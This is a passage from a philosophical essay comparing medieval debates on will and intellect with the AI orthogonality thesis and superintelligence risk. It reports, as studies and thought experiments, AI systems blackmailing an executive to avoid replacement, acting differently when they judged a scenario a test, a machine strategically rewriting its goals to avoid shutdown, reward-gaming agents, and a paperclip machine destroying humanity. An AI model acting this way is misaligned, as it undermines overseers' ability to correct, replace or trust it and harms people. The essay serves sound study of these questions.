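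Hume also disagrees with Ockham about what someone who chooses evil knows. In Ockham's account, Marie can want to worship foreign gods while her intellect correctly judges this to be wrong. For Hume, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger need not be mistaken about anything, and has no judgement of right reason to defy.

### Influence or likeness?

There is good evidence of scholastic influence up to and including Leibniz. In one set of replies, Descartes answers theologians who had appealed to an article of faith about creation. He also quotes Lombard's *Sentences* there, though on the subject of hellfire. In his second letter of 1630, he writes that eternal truths are true only because God knows them as true. Suárez had written the reverse, that God knows such truths because they are true, and many historians think Descartes had that passage in mind. Leibniz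 refers to Aquinas on angels and uses a technical term from Scotus. He also knew that the argument was older than Descartes. In the paper on justice, he attributes the voluntarist view to some philosophers and to theologians of both the Catholic and Reformed churches.

Hobbes links the scholastics to Hume on question (c). In *Leviathan* (1651), he rejects the schools' definition of the will as a rational appetite because, on that definition, nobody could act voluntarily against reason. A voluntarist would welcome that argument, but Hobbes concludes that the will is simply the last appetite before an action, which is much closer to Hume's view than to Scotus's.

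Hume is harder to connect with the Middle Ages. In his section on motives he names no scholastic and refers to them only once, to sneer at "the frivolous subtilties of the schools". He describes the belief he is attacking as both ancient and modern, and it goes back at least to Plato. According to *Hume's 'A Treatise of Human Nature'* (2009), a Cambridge introduction, he was more directly concerned with modern theories such as that of Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher who thought virtue consisted in the rule of reason and religion over the passions. Clarke had argued with Leibniz in 1715–16 over whether God's mere will could be a sufficient reason for a choice. So Hume was answering someone who had taken part in the older dispute, but on the subject of human motives.

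Historians disagree about how much of modern thought the medieval dispute explains. J. B. Schneewind, in *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998), traces modern moral philosophy partly to the quarrel over voluntarism. On his account, voluntarism's opponents, of whom Leibniz is a clear example, wanted a God whom people could love and whose justice they could understand, so they looked for moral principles that God and human beings share.

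Hans Blumenberg argues in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that late medieval theologians made God's power so absolute that people could no longer trust the world to suit them, and that modern science began as their way of looking after themselves. In *The Theological Origins of Modernity* (2008), Michael Gillespie gives a similar role to nominalism, the view, associated with Ockham, that only individual things exist and general terms are signs for them.

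Critics think this story is exaggerated, and Ockham's denial that God ever acts in a disorderly way supports them. *Capacity and Volition* (1990), William Courtenay's history of the distinction between absolute and ordained power, finds that theologians did not originally use it to suggest that God might overturn the present order. Descartes's doctrine is also more extreme than anything in Ockham, so he can't simply have inherited it.

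The modern writers who separate intelligence from goals refer to Hume. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom mentions Hume's theory of motivation and some of its recent defenders, though he says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who defends the same thesis, appeals to Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" in an article for the website Arbital. Neither cites a scholastic, so any medieval influence on them is indirect. Influence isn't needed to explain the similarity to medieval voluntarism, since anyone who has acted against their better judgement has a reason to doubt that knowing the good is enough to make someone choose it.

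## Must a superintelligence's goals follow its understanding?

In the best-known modern example, someone gives a machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine becomes superintelligent and turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the people who built it. It does this even though it can predict what people will do and can explain better than any philosopher why they think killing is wrong. The example raises question (c), whether an agent's judgement of the good settles its choice, for a mind that nobody assumes to be good.

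### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky now defends the orthogonality thesis, but he once held the opposite view. In the mailing-list post *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that most goals serve other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue because her nose itches. If she keeps asking what each goal is for, she eventually reaches goals that evolution or her upbringing gave her, which have no justification. Yudkowsky thought that a far more intelligent mind would question all its goals and look for one that justified itself, much as philosophers had looked for a First Cause. He expected any such goal to hold for every mind, so he expected superintelligent beings to be ethical.

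He went further in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He argued that arbitrary goals would fade as a mind redesigned itself, because nothing supported them, while rational goals would fit with everything else the mind knew. He gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence the rational goals become certain to prevail, at least in machines that humans could design. He allowed that people might not survive this, because the ultimate good might require using their atoms for something else.

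Yudkowsky later described how he gave this up. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traces his first doubt to 2000, when he realized that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if nothing is objectively right. To plan for that case, he had to work out how to give a machine a morality it would not discover for itself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he says he had thought of "should" as a force that moves any mind that works out what it should do. He had also assumed, without noticing, that such a force would be the same thing as what people mean by "right".

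The last step came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a device that forces certain outcomes without thinking. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how comparing this device with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of a process that steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. An intelligent version would have a model linking actions to outcomes, and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. He concluded that the same kind of model would work with any utility function.

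This exposes a gap in the 1998 argument. A mind will drop a goal for lacking a justification only if it already cares whether its goals are justified.

### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that almost any degree of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

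The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may not count as having a goal unless the goal is connected to how the system makes decisions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. The phrase "in principle" limits the claim to which agents are logically possible. Bostrom notes that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

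*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that these exceptions rule out an indefinitely large number of combinations, and so defeat the thesis. They may well rule out that many, but that doesn't support the hope that intelligence brings goodness. The exceptions don't rule out the paperclip goal, which is simple and easy to connect to decisions, and which intelligence helps to achieve.

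Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe another kind of exception. Suppose the paperclip machine is still weak enough for its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and lets them check that it has done so, because it will make more paperclips this way than if they switch it off. Miller and his co-authors conclude that some environments rule out certain combinations of intelligence and goals, though they accept that almost any combination is possible in some environment. A machine with no rivals would have no reason to make the change. The weak machine changes its goals because people have power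 over it, and it needn't have learned anything about what is good.

Bostrom gives two main reasons for the thesis. One is that planning works the same way whatever the plan is for. The other is that human minds are a small cluster among all possible minds, so we shouldn't assume our own motives are typical. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay than one with human values.

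Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, because a superintelligence could then learn any moral truth without wanting anything new. But Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, in any of three ways:

- Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but it might also have a desire strong enough to override them.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
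- Someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still pursues whatever goal its builders chose.

Bostrom makes a similar point about moral facts. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. He illustrates the difference between intelligence and full rationality with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

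These replies are not equally strong. Someone who thinks full knowledge of the good overrides every other desire will reject the first of the three. The second, like the reply about moral facts, depends heavily on treating intelligence as skill at planning, a view some of Bostrom's critics dispute.

### Same beliefs, opposite choices

In decision theory, an agent chooses the act *a* for which this sum is largest:

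Σ P(o|a) U(o), added up over all possible outcomes o

P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the value the agent places on that outcome. The first term represents the agent's beliefs and the second its goals.

Suppose a computer runs a paperclip factory and detects a leak that will probably poison the town's water. It can keep the factory running or stop it for repairs, which will probably take weeks but have a small chance of being quick. The table shows two possible goals, one that counts only paperclips and one that counts only the town's safety.

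| Outcome | P if it keeps running | P if it repairs | U (paperclips) | U (town) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many paperclips, town poisoned | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Many paperclips, town safe | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| Few paperclips, town safe | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 |

With the paperclip goal, the sums are:

- Keep running: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10
- Repair: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

With the town goal, they are:

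- Keep running: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1
- Repair: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5

A computer with the first goal keeps the factory running, and a computer with the second repairs the leak, although both assign the same probabilities. More intelligence would give both better probabilities and might reveal new options, which can change what they do. If they learned that the leak was harmless, the second would value the two acts equally, but the first would still place no value on the town.

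The formula doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes that beliefs and goals are separate, which opponents of the thesis deny. But it does show that they have to argue either that learning what is good changes U or that a mind that keeps P and U separate could never become superintelligent.

### What would make a superintelligence good?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out what the first of these arguments needs. According to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, intelligence would guarantee goodness only if three claims were all true:

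1. Moral realism is true, so there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. Any such agent that knows them must act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If only the first two claims hold, the factory computer could learn that poisoning the town is objectively wrong and keep the factory running anyway. He compares this to a machine that learns its plan breaks the Ten Commandments but has no interest in them.

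The third claim is a very strong form of motivational internalism. In its usual form, internalism holds only that whoever sincerely judges an act right is moved, at least somewhat, to do it. That motivation might be too weak to change what the computer does. Suppose moral knowledge makes the paperclip computer care about the town as well, with a weight *w*. Running the factory scores 10 + w and repairing the leak scores 2.8 + 5w, so the computer repairs the leak only if *w* is greater than 1.8. With a smaller weight, its moral knowledge moves it somewhat, as internalism requires, but it still poisons the town.

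None of the three claims is eccentric. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

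Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the chance that it is true lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. Even if it were true, it might not save humanity. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a perfectly good machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He also mentions a possibility between the two extremes, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong: a superintelligence revising its goals might end up with one of a limited number of final goals, only some of them good for us. Its builders would then have to start it off in the right direction.

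### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say that the usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous has two premises. The first is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but think the argument relies on using "intelligence" in a different sense in each.

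In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes thinking about ethics. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Müller and Cannon argue that neither meaning works for both premises. If both premises mean general intelligence, a superintelligence should be able to reject its goal, since even a person raised to care only about paperclips could think about that goal and give it up. With instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine would get out of control. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board.

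Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent machine that wants to win at Go. People who think such a machine would be dangerous expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise all this but never realise that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström answers that the machine can consider this thought but may have no reason to accept it. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the thought is false. If it means something independent of the machine's goals, the machine might accept it and still not care, unless the Tall Order is true. He thinks people revise their goals readily partly because they don't clearly know what their final goals are.

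The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence could not see that preserving ecosystems is worthier than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström replied that the final goal of a machine that switched would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. He admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

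I think Müller and Cannon are right about the ambiguity, but I also think instrumental intelligence is enough to make a machine dangerous. A chess program is harmless because its beliefs cover only chess. A machine that made plans involving people would need accurate beliefs about them, including what they consider wrong and how they react to it. Those beliefs can all go into P, making the machine more capable without changing U. Müller and Cannon grant that such a superintelligent agent is possible, although they suspect it would need to understand ethical reflection. They would have to show that it couldn't understand ethical reflection without coming to care about the conclusions.

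### Knowing what is right without a motive to do it

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence could understand what is good without wanting it. It might be the best moral philosopher ever and able to rewrite its goals, but it would need a motive to do so. If it wants only paperclips, it will judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips result, and giving up the goal will almost always mean fewer. In a short summary of his article, Dung compares this to someone who wants his football team to win. Losing that desire would be bad by the standard of the desire itself, because he might then join the other side.

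The obvious objection is that people change their final goals. Dung answers that perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which nobody revises, or that perhaps humans and machines are different. The first answer isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers override the drive to eat for something they think more important. A better answer is that people want many things at once and use some of their desires to criticise others, as a woman does when she leaves a well-paid job at a tobacco company because she cares about her customers' health. A machine with several goals might do the same, but moral reflection would improve its behaviour only if one of those goals already favoured morality.

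Dung also thinks that internalism offers less protection than it seems to. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely judging that anything is right or wrong, perhaps because she uses moral words without fully meaning them. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but it would be just as dangerous whether or not its moral judgments were sincere.

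A moral realist could reply that a machine without sincere moral judgements would lack some knowledge and so wouldn't be superintelligent in every respect. Dung could accept this, as long as the missing knowledge didn't make the machine worse at planning.

He finds some positive support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its programmers specify. Programmers can train a system to be very good at maximising almost any reward. Some video-game systems have learned to move endlessly in circles because that earned them points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be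 possible but unlikely.

### The case against orthogonality

The difference between possible and likely matters for most of the criticism. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis only as a possibility and then treat it as a reason to think hostile AI probable. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) attacks the thesis more directly in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, on the same site, and is about 85% confident of moral realism but only about 50% confident of the thesis.

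The post mainly argues that skill at planning is one part of a general ability to reason, so we have no more reason to expect a superintelligence to be good at planning and bad at ethics than to expect it to reason well about everything except black holes. It would certainly know mathematics, and if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral ones. The blogger also thinks that being able to imagine a brilliant machine that only wants to make paperclips proves little. We can imagine a brilliant being that reasons well about everything except evolution, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

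This is a reasonable case for Häggström's second condition, that a superintelligence could find out the moral truth. It is a much weaker case for the third. Learning calculus doesn't make a machine want to do calculus. The post tries to link understanding to motivation with the example of Parfit's man, who would start to care about his Tuesdays if he were fully rational. But Parfit describes him as having no false beliefs, so it is hard to see what mistake more knowledge would correct.

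One reader of the post doubted the second condition too. The reader argued that reasoning makes beliefs more coherent, but false moral views can be fully coherent, so minds that start with different beliefs may never reach the same truth. The blogger replied that reasoning can also grasp new truths, which is plausible for mathematics but disputed for morality.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argues against the thesis without relying on moral truth. The argument starts from the number of possibilities an agent would have to compare if it judged everything by a single goal. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, more than any computer could evaluate. Animals avoid this problem because evolution has given them many partial values that immediately rule out most options. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry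 before the berry can poison it.

Heylighen thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid it in a similar way. They learn from human writing which words plausibly come next, and so absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge, without separating the two. If someone asked such a model to design a paperclip factory, he argues, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing suggests using it.

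This is a good argument against a machine that compares every possible plan, but a paperclip machine could use shortcuts instead, as people do. Someone obsessed with getting rich can plan very well without listing every obstacle, and the shortcuts he learns from experience needn't be kind. Human writing also contains plenty of fraud and murder, so a model that learns to continue it also learns how villains think. As Dung notes, companies train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning, so human writing isn't the only influence on what they do.

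Experiments show that a language model can state a moral norm and then break it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one test, the model controlled an email account containing messages that showed an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead. Another version of the test asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

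The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so we can't infer from these rates how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The models may also have been role-playing, and an internalist could deny that they sincerely judged blackmail to be wrong. Still, one real case is enough to show that a system can write down the right norm and act against it. The tests covered only models from 2025, which are far from superintelligent, and a more intelligent system might behave differently. Better behaviour in later models wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis either, since they might behave well only because their developers trained them to.

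## Where the medieval and AI arguments match and differ

Some recent writers have used medieval theology directly in arguments about AI. The boldest think the theology shows that a truly intelligent machine would be safe.

### Would a true intellect be safe?

In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, the Thomist Gonçalo Costa argues that films such as *The Terminator* assume voluntarism. Their machines become brilliant, conclude that people are a threat, and use their intelligence only to win. Costa thinks these films treat the will as "sovereign and blind" and the intellect as a calculator that finds means to ends it never examines. He thinks no machine could have a real intellect, but that one that did would see more clearly than we do that exterminating humanity is evil, and so would never do it.

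Scotus and Ockham thought people can know by reason what they ought to do, and can will against this knowledge. Costa attacks the view that people can use reason to serve their desires but not to criticise them, and he traces it from the late Middle Ages to Nietzsche. Neither Scotus nor Ockham held that view, which is much closer to Hume's.

Costa also argues that if a superior mind could rationally decide to exterminate humanity, then Hitler's conclusions might have been more rational than those of the Allies. But people who fear a superintelligence claim only that killing everyone might serve its goal, not that the goal would be reasonable.

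Aquinas himself is more of a problem for Costa, because he believed that a hostile mind with a genuine intellect existed. In the *Summa*'s treatment of the fallen angels, New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, he says the highest angel who fell was probably the highest of all. "Cherubim" means fullness of knowledge, while "seraphim" means those on fire with love. Aquinas calls the first angel to sin a cherub because knowledge is compatible with mortal sin and love of God is not. Costa allows that passions can stop the will from following the intellect, but this angel had no passions. Aquinas adds that envy followed the angel's pride, so that he came to resent the good of human beings.

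In *Playing God*, Micah Redding, who directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, argues that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions reject the orthogonality thesis because they take intelligence itself to be alignment with the good. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who says that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it. Redding admits that a superintelligent Satan should then be impossible. He answers that Satan is "not a superintelligence at all", but something more like a virus or a parasite. In support, he cites the critic René Girard, who denied that Satan has any real being, and Dante, whose Satan is a monster stuck in ice that his own wings keep frozen.

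Redding calls this a kind of consensus answer, but Lombard and Aquinas didn't give it. It also wouldn't make AI safe, since a virus can kill people without understanding anything. If a machine has to seek the good to count as intelligent, the paperclip machine isn't intelligent, but people would still have to stop it. Redding advises bringing AI systems into "relationships of reason and communication and love and trust". This is sensible, but it suggests he doesn't expect intelligence to produce goodness on its own.

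*Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without theology. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. But it also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike physical laws. If they can, being a moral agent doesn't guarantee that the AI will adopt those values. The paper's weaker claim elsewhere, that there is "a decent chance" humans and AI would agree about values, fits its premises better.

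### Do language models have an intellect?

The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan (2024), in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, uses Aquinas's angels to argue that today's AI has no mind. He wants a theory of intelligence that doesn't simply favour creatures like us, and angels are a good test because they have no bodies. On his reading of Aquinas, a mind is free from material limits in two ways. Its intellect can grasp what horses are in general, not only the particular horses it has met, and its will directs its thinking and sets its goals. He thinks language models do neither. They recombine what people have written, as a cave echoes a voice, and they have no purposes of their own.

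Jagannathan also compares a chatbot's output to the speech of angels, who in Aquinas's view don't really speak to people but only simulate the sounds of speech. The comparison partly works against him, because an angel understands what it is conveying, so simulated speech doesn't show a lack of understanding. His requirement that minds set their own goals also needs qualification, since Aquinas thinks nature gives everyone the same final goal, happiness, and that people choose only how to pursue it.

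In a follow-up essay, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, Jagannathan suggests that demons are a better model for the harm AI already does. Demons were supposed to work on people's imaginations, so that victims acted on false beliefs and their actions seemed both their own and not their own. He sees something similar in people whose picture of the world comes from screens and machine-written text. The alignment problem interests him mainly as a fan of science fiction.

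Even if language models have no will, the alignment problem remains. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek says that an AI might have virtue if virtue is only a stable and reliable disposition, but that Aquinas's full account makes this highly unlikely. The same distinction applies to vice. A system reliably disposed to deceive people would still deceive them, even though it wouldn't be wicked in Aquinas's sense.

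### AI in God's place

In his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV warned against treating AI as a replacement for God. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, told a reporter that AI "displaces God". In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the centre's research director, Gregory Kaebnick, responds by applying Socrates' question from the *Euthyphro* to AI. He asks whether good things would be good because AI chose them, or whether AI would choose them because they are good.

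Kaebnick finds that the dilemma loses its force when applied to AI, because AI and goodness are obviously separate, while believers find it hard to think of God apart from goodness. An AI's choice wouldn't make something good, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad.

He is right, and this makes theological voluntarism a poor match for the worry about AI. If God's will makes things right, it can't conflict with what is right. Ockham's God can't sin, because he has no obligations. A misaligned machine, however, has goals that conflict with a standard outside it, such as moral truth or the wishes of the people who built it. Calling the machine misaligned therefore assumes that its will doesn't set the standard. Question (c), whether a machine that understood the standard would follow it, remains open.

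The best objection is that the developer, not the machine, should occupy God's place in the comparison. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude. The constitution makes the company's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, followed by the businesses that use Claude and then individual users. A model that treated these commands as the whole of morality would resemble a creature in Ockham's theory, for whom doing evil means breaching an obligation. The old problem of terrible commands would then return, because a perfectly obedient model would blackmail someone if the company ordered it to.

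This resemblance is real, but it is limited to obedience. A company can decide whose instructions its model should follow when they conflict, but it can't make blackmail right by ordering the model to do it. The constitution also sets out ethical values, not only a chain of command.

### Four answers to three questions

The table compares three medieval theologians with Bostrom. The entries for Scotus and Ockham on (a) simplify views that scholars still dispute.

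| | (a) Is moral truth prior to God's will? | (b) Does God's knowledge of the good settle what God wills? | (c) Does an agent's judgement of the good settle its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Yes, but its source is God's own wisdom | Partly. It rules out unwise worlds and leaves a choice among wise ones | Largely. The will follows reason, but no limited good compels it |
| Scotus | Yes for "do not hate God", no for most commandments about other people | Only for God's love of himself, not for how God treats creatures | No. The will can refuse at the very moment it accepts |
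| Ockham | No on Osborne's reading, partly yes on Adams's | Not for creatures, and intellect and will in God are one thing, so neither guides the other | No. The will can reject even perfect happiness |
| Bostrom | Not addressed | Not addressed | No, if "good" means morally good |

Only (c) allows a direct comparison, and even there Bostrom's "no" differs from Scotus's. Scotus thinks someone can judge an option best, all things considered, and still refuse it. A machine that always chooses the act with the highest expected value never does this. Its choices fit the rule that Thomists use against Scotus in *The Angelic Will*, that nobody prefers a thing without judging it better here and now. The paperclip machine does harm because its scoring of outcomes leaves out what is good, not because it acts against its own judgement.

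In this respect the machine fits intellectualism better than humans do. *Voluntarism and PSR* (2014), a post on the philosopher Edward Feser's blog, suggests as a simplification that intellectualists see people as intellects that have wills, and voluntarists see them as wills that have intellects. The paperclip machine fits neither description, because it has a goal and an ability to plan but no power to decide whether to follow the goal.

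A Thomist could object that the machine doesn't judge anything, because a high score isn't a judgement that something is good. That is a fair point about the meaning of "judgement", but it doesn't affect the comparison with Scotus, because the machine still has nothing like free will as Scotus understood it.

### Why an angel is a closer match than God

For Aquinas, only God's will is its own rule, while every created will has to follow a higher rule. He concludes in Question 63 that any rational creature, considered in its own nature, can sin, and that if one cannot sin, that is due to grace. In this argument, an AI belongs with the creatures. Like an angel, a superintelligence would have been made by another being and would understand far more than we do.

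The strongest objection to comparing a superintelligence with an angel is that an angel starts out good. Aquinas says no demon is evil by nature, because every intellectual nature is inclined towards the good in general. So he had to explain how a will that was made good could turn to evil. We have no guarantee that a machine starts with this inclination, and may instead have to explain how it could come to want what is good.

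This is a big difference, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks intelligence brings goodness. If superb understanding couldn't keep an angel loyal even with a natural inclination to the good, it is presumably even less likely to keep a machine good without that inclination. A reader who doesn't believe in Lucifer has no reason to treat his fall as evidence. Still, it is significant that even Aquinas, who tied the will so closely to the intellect, had to make room in his theory for a brilliant mind that chooses badly.

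### A will with one affection

Aquinas contrasts the angels with things naturally inclined to some particular good. Such things can bring evil with them. Fire consumes whatever it touches, and a fox hunts with cunning and deceit. Aquinas doesn't call the fox evil, since slyness is natural to it. The paperclip machine is like the fox, because it would deceive people only to achieve its goal.

Scotus's half-made angel, which wants only its own advantage, is an even closer match because it also has an intellect. According to *Duns Scotus on the Human Will*, Scotus thinks the affection for advantage is no freer than a stone's natural tendency. That affection seeks its own fulfilment, and something else moves it. Dung's machine with a single final goal is in much the same position, since learning what is right would rarely give it a reason to change that goal.

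Scotus thought that a free will can restrain its strongest inclination. Giving a machine a second goal wouldn't reproduce this power. The factory computer that came to care about the town as well as paperclips had two concerns, as a complete angel has two affections, but the total score still determined what it did.

The angel wants its own happiness, while the machine might let someone melt it down to make paperclips. This difference does little to weaken the comparison, which concerns how a desire moves an agent rather than what the desire is for. A more serious objection is that actual AI systems may not have one fixed goal, since language models learn from the writing of millions of people who wanted different things. The comparison therefore fits the agents in Bostrom's argument much better than today's chatbots.

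A proposal on the website LessWrong, *Why should AI be moral*, would deliberately make a model more like the half-made angel. It would teach the model that its own well-being depends on acting morally, perhaps by training it on invented stories in which an AI discovers that morality is in its interest. Anselm would not call such a model just, because it would do right only for its own advantage. People who care only about safety might not mind. But if the model ever learned that morality conflicted with its interests, it would have no other reason to behave well.

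### One word for two abilities

Costa and Bostrom disagree partly because they use the word "intelligence" differently. Costa means the scholastic intellect, which includes a grasp of the good, while Bostrom means roughly skill at planning. It could be true both that a mind with a complete scholastic intellect would know that killing everyone is evil and that a superb planner might not have such an intellect.

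*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. It argues that the two must be different because "if intelligence implied wisdom, orthogonality would be false". This won't persuade anyone who already thinks the orthogonality thesis is false, but the distinction is still useful.

Even with better vocabulary, people would disagree about whether a mind could become superhuman at planning without learning to judge its goals, and about whether a correct judgement would move it to act.

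*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on LessWrong, argues that if an alien credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. Planning to make paperclips therefore doesn't require an unusual kind of mind, and the article concludes that an agent could do the same planning without the alien's offer.

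A scholastic could reply that we would want the paperclips for the money, and the money in order to live well, so the example shows only that intelligent beings can want paperclips as a means. This is a good reply, but if the planning would be the same whatever its purpose, the scholastic still needs to explain why a machine couldn't want paperclips for their own sake. Aquinas would answer that every intellect naturally wants the good in general, but Bostrom has no reason to assume this about a machine.

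### What has no counterpart in AI

According to the doctrine of divine simplicity, God's knowing and willing are the same thing. No AI has this kind of unity. The nearest modern idea is Heylighen's argument that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both helped them survive. What an animal learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence is never neutral. But this is also true of Aquinas's fox, which uses its intelligence to kill hens. A machine's values might likewise develop together with its knowledge and still be bad.

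God also loves his own goodness necessarily, as even Scotus, who left God very free in dealing with creatures, thought. This love gives God a final end that can't be bad, because God is goodness itself. We have no reason to think an AI must love goodness. An AI that necessarily loved itself above everything else would be alarming, because it would not be goodness itself.

The theologians also believed that a perfect creator had made every will good, so they had to trace the first evil to a creature. Human engineers make mistakes, so an AI could go wrong the first time it runs, as in Aquinas's example of a leg that limps from birth.

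Medieval theologians had a reason not to blame God for what the angels did, but nobody has a similar reason to excuse the makers of AI. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) compares AI agents with the Watchers, angels in an ancient Jewish story who agree to go down to Earth and take human wives, though it stresses that an AI agent is not an angel. It warns that phrases such as "rogue AI collective" lead readers to blame the AI and look less closely at the people who designed, deployed and supervised it.

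The AI debate also does not depend on free will in the way the medieval one did. According to a review of Hoffmann's book, voluntarists had lasting trouble explaining how a will could move itself, and intellectualists had lasting trouble explaining how natural causes could fail to determine the intellect, and the will along with it. These problems mattered because the theologians wanted to know whether sinners deserved punishment. But a machine can be dangerous even if earlier causes determine everything it does.

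### Possible and likely

Many of the medieval theologians' and Bostrom's claims are about what is possible. Ockham doesn't suggest that God will command hatred, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply that most superintelligent machines would be hostile. But some of the theologians also made claims about what usually happens. In one of his Gifford Lectures, Alexander Broadie argues that for Scotus the will is free but "always, or almost always" acts as the intellect directs. If Broadie is right, Scotus and Aquinas would rarely disagree about what a person will do.

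Aquinas thought that more angels stayed loyal than fell, because sin goes against an intellect's natural inclination, and what is against nature happens less often. He didn't think the same was true of human beings, because bodily pleasures lead them astray. But he also thought that higher angels, though less prone to sin, had a stronger motive for it, because they had more to be proud of. He gave more weight to the motive, so he thought the highest angel had probably fallen. He therefore didn't think that greater understanding always made a fall less likely. He makes a similar argument in his *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated as *Of God and His Creatures*).

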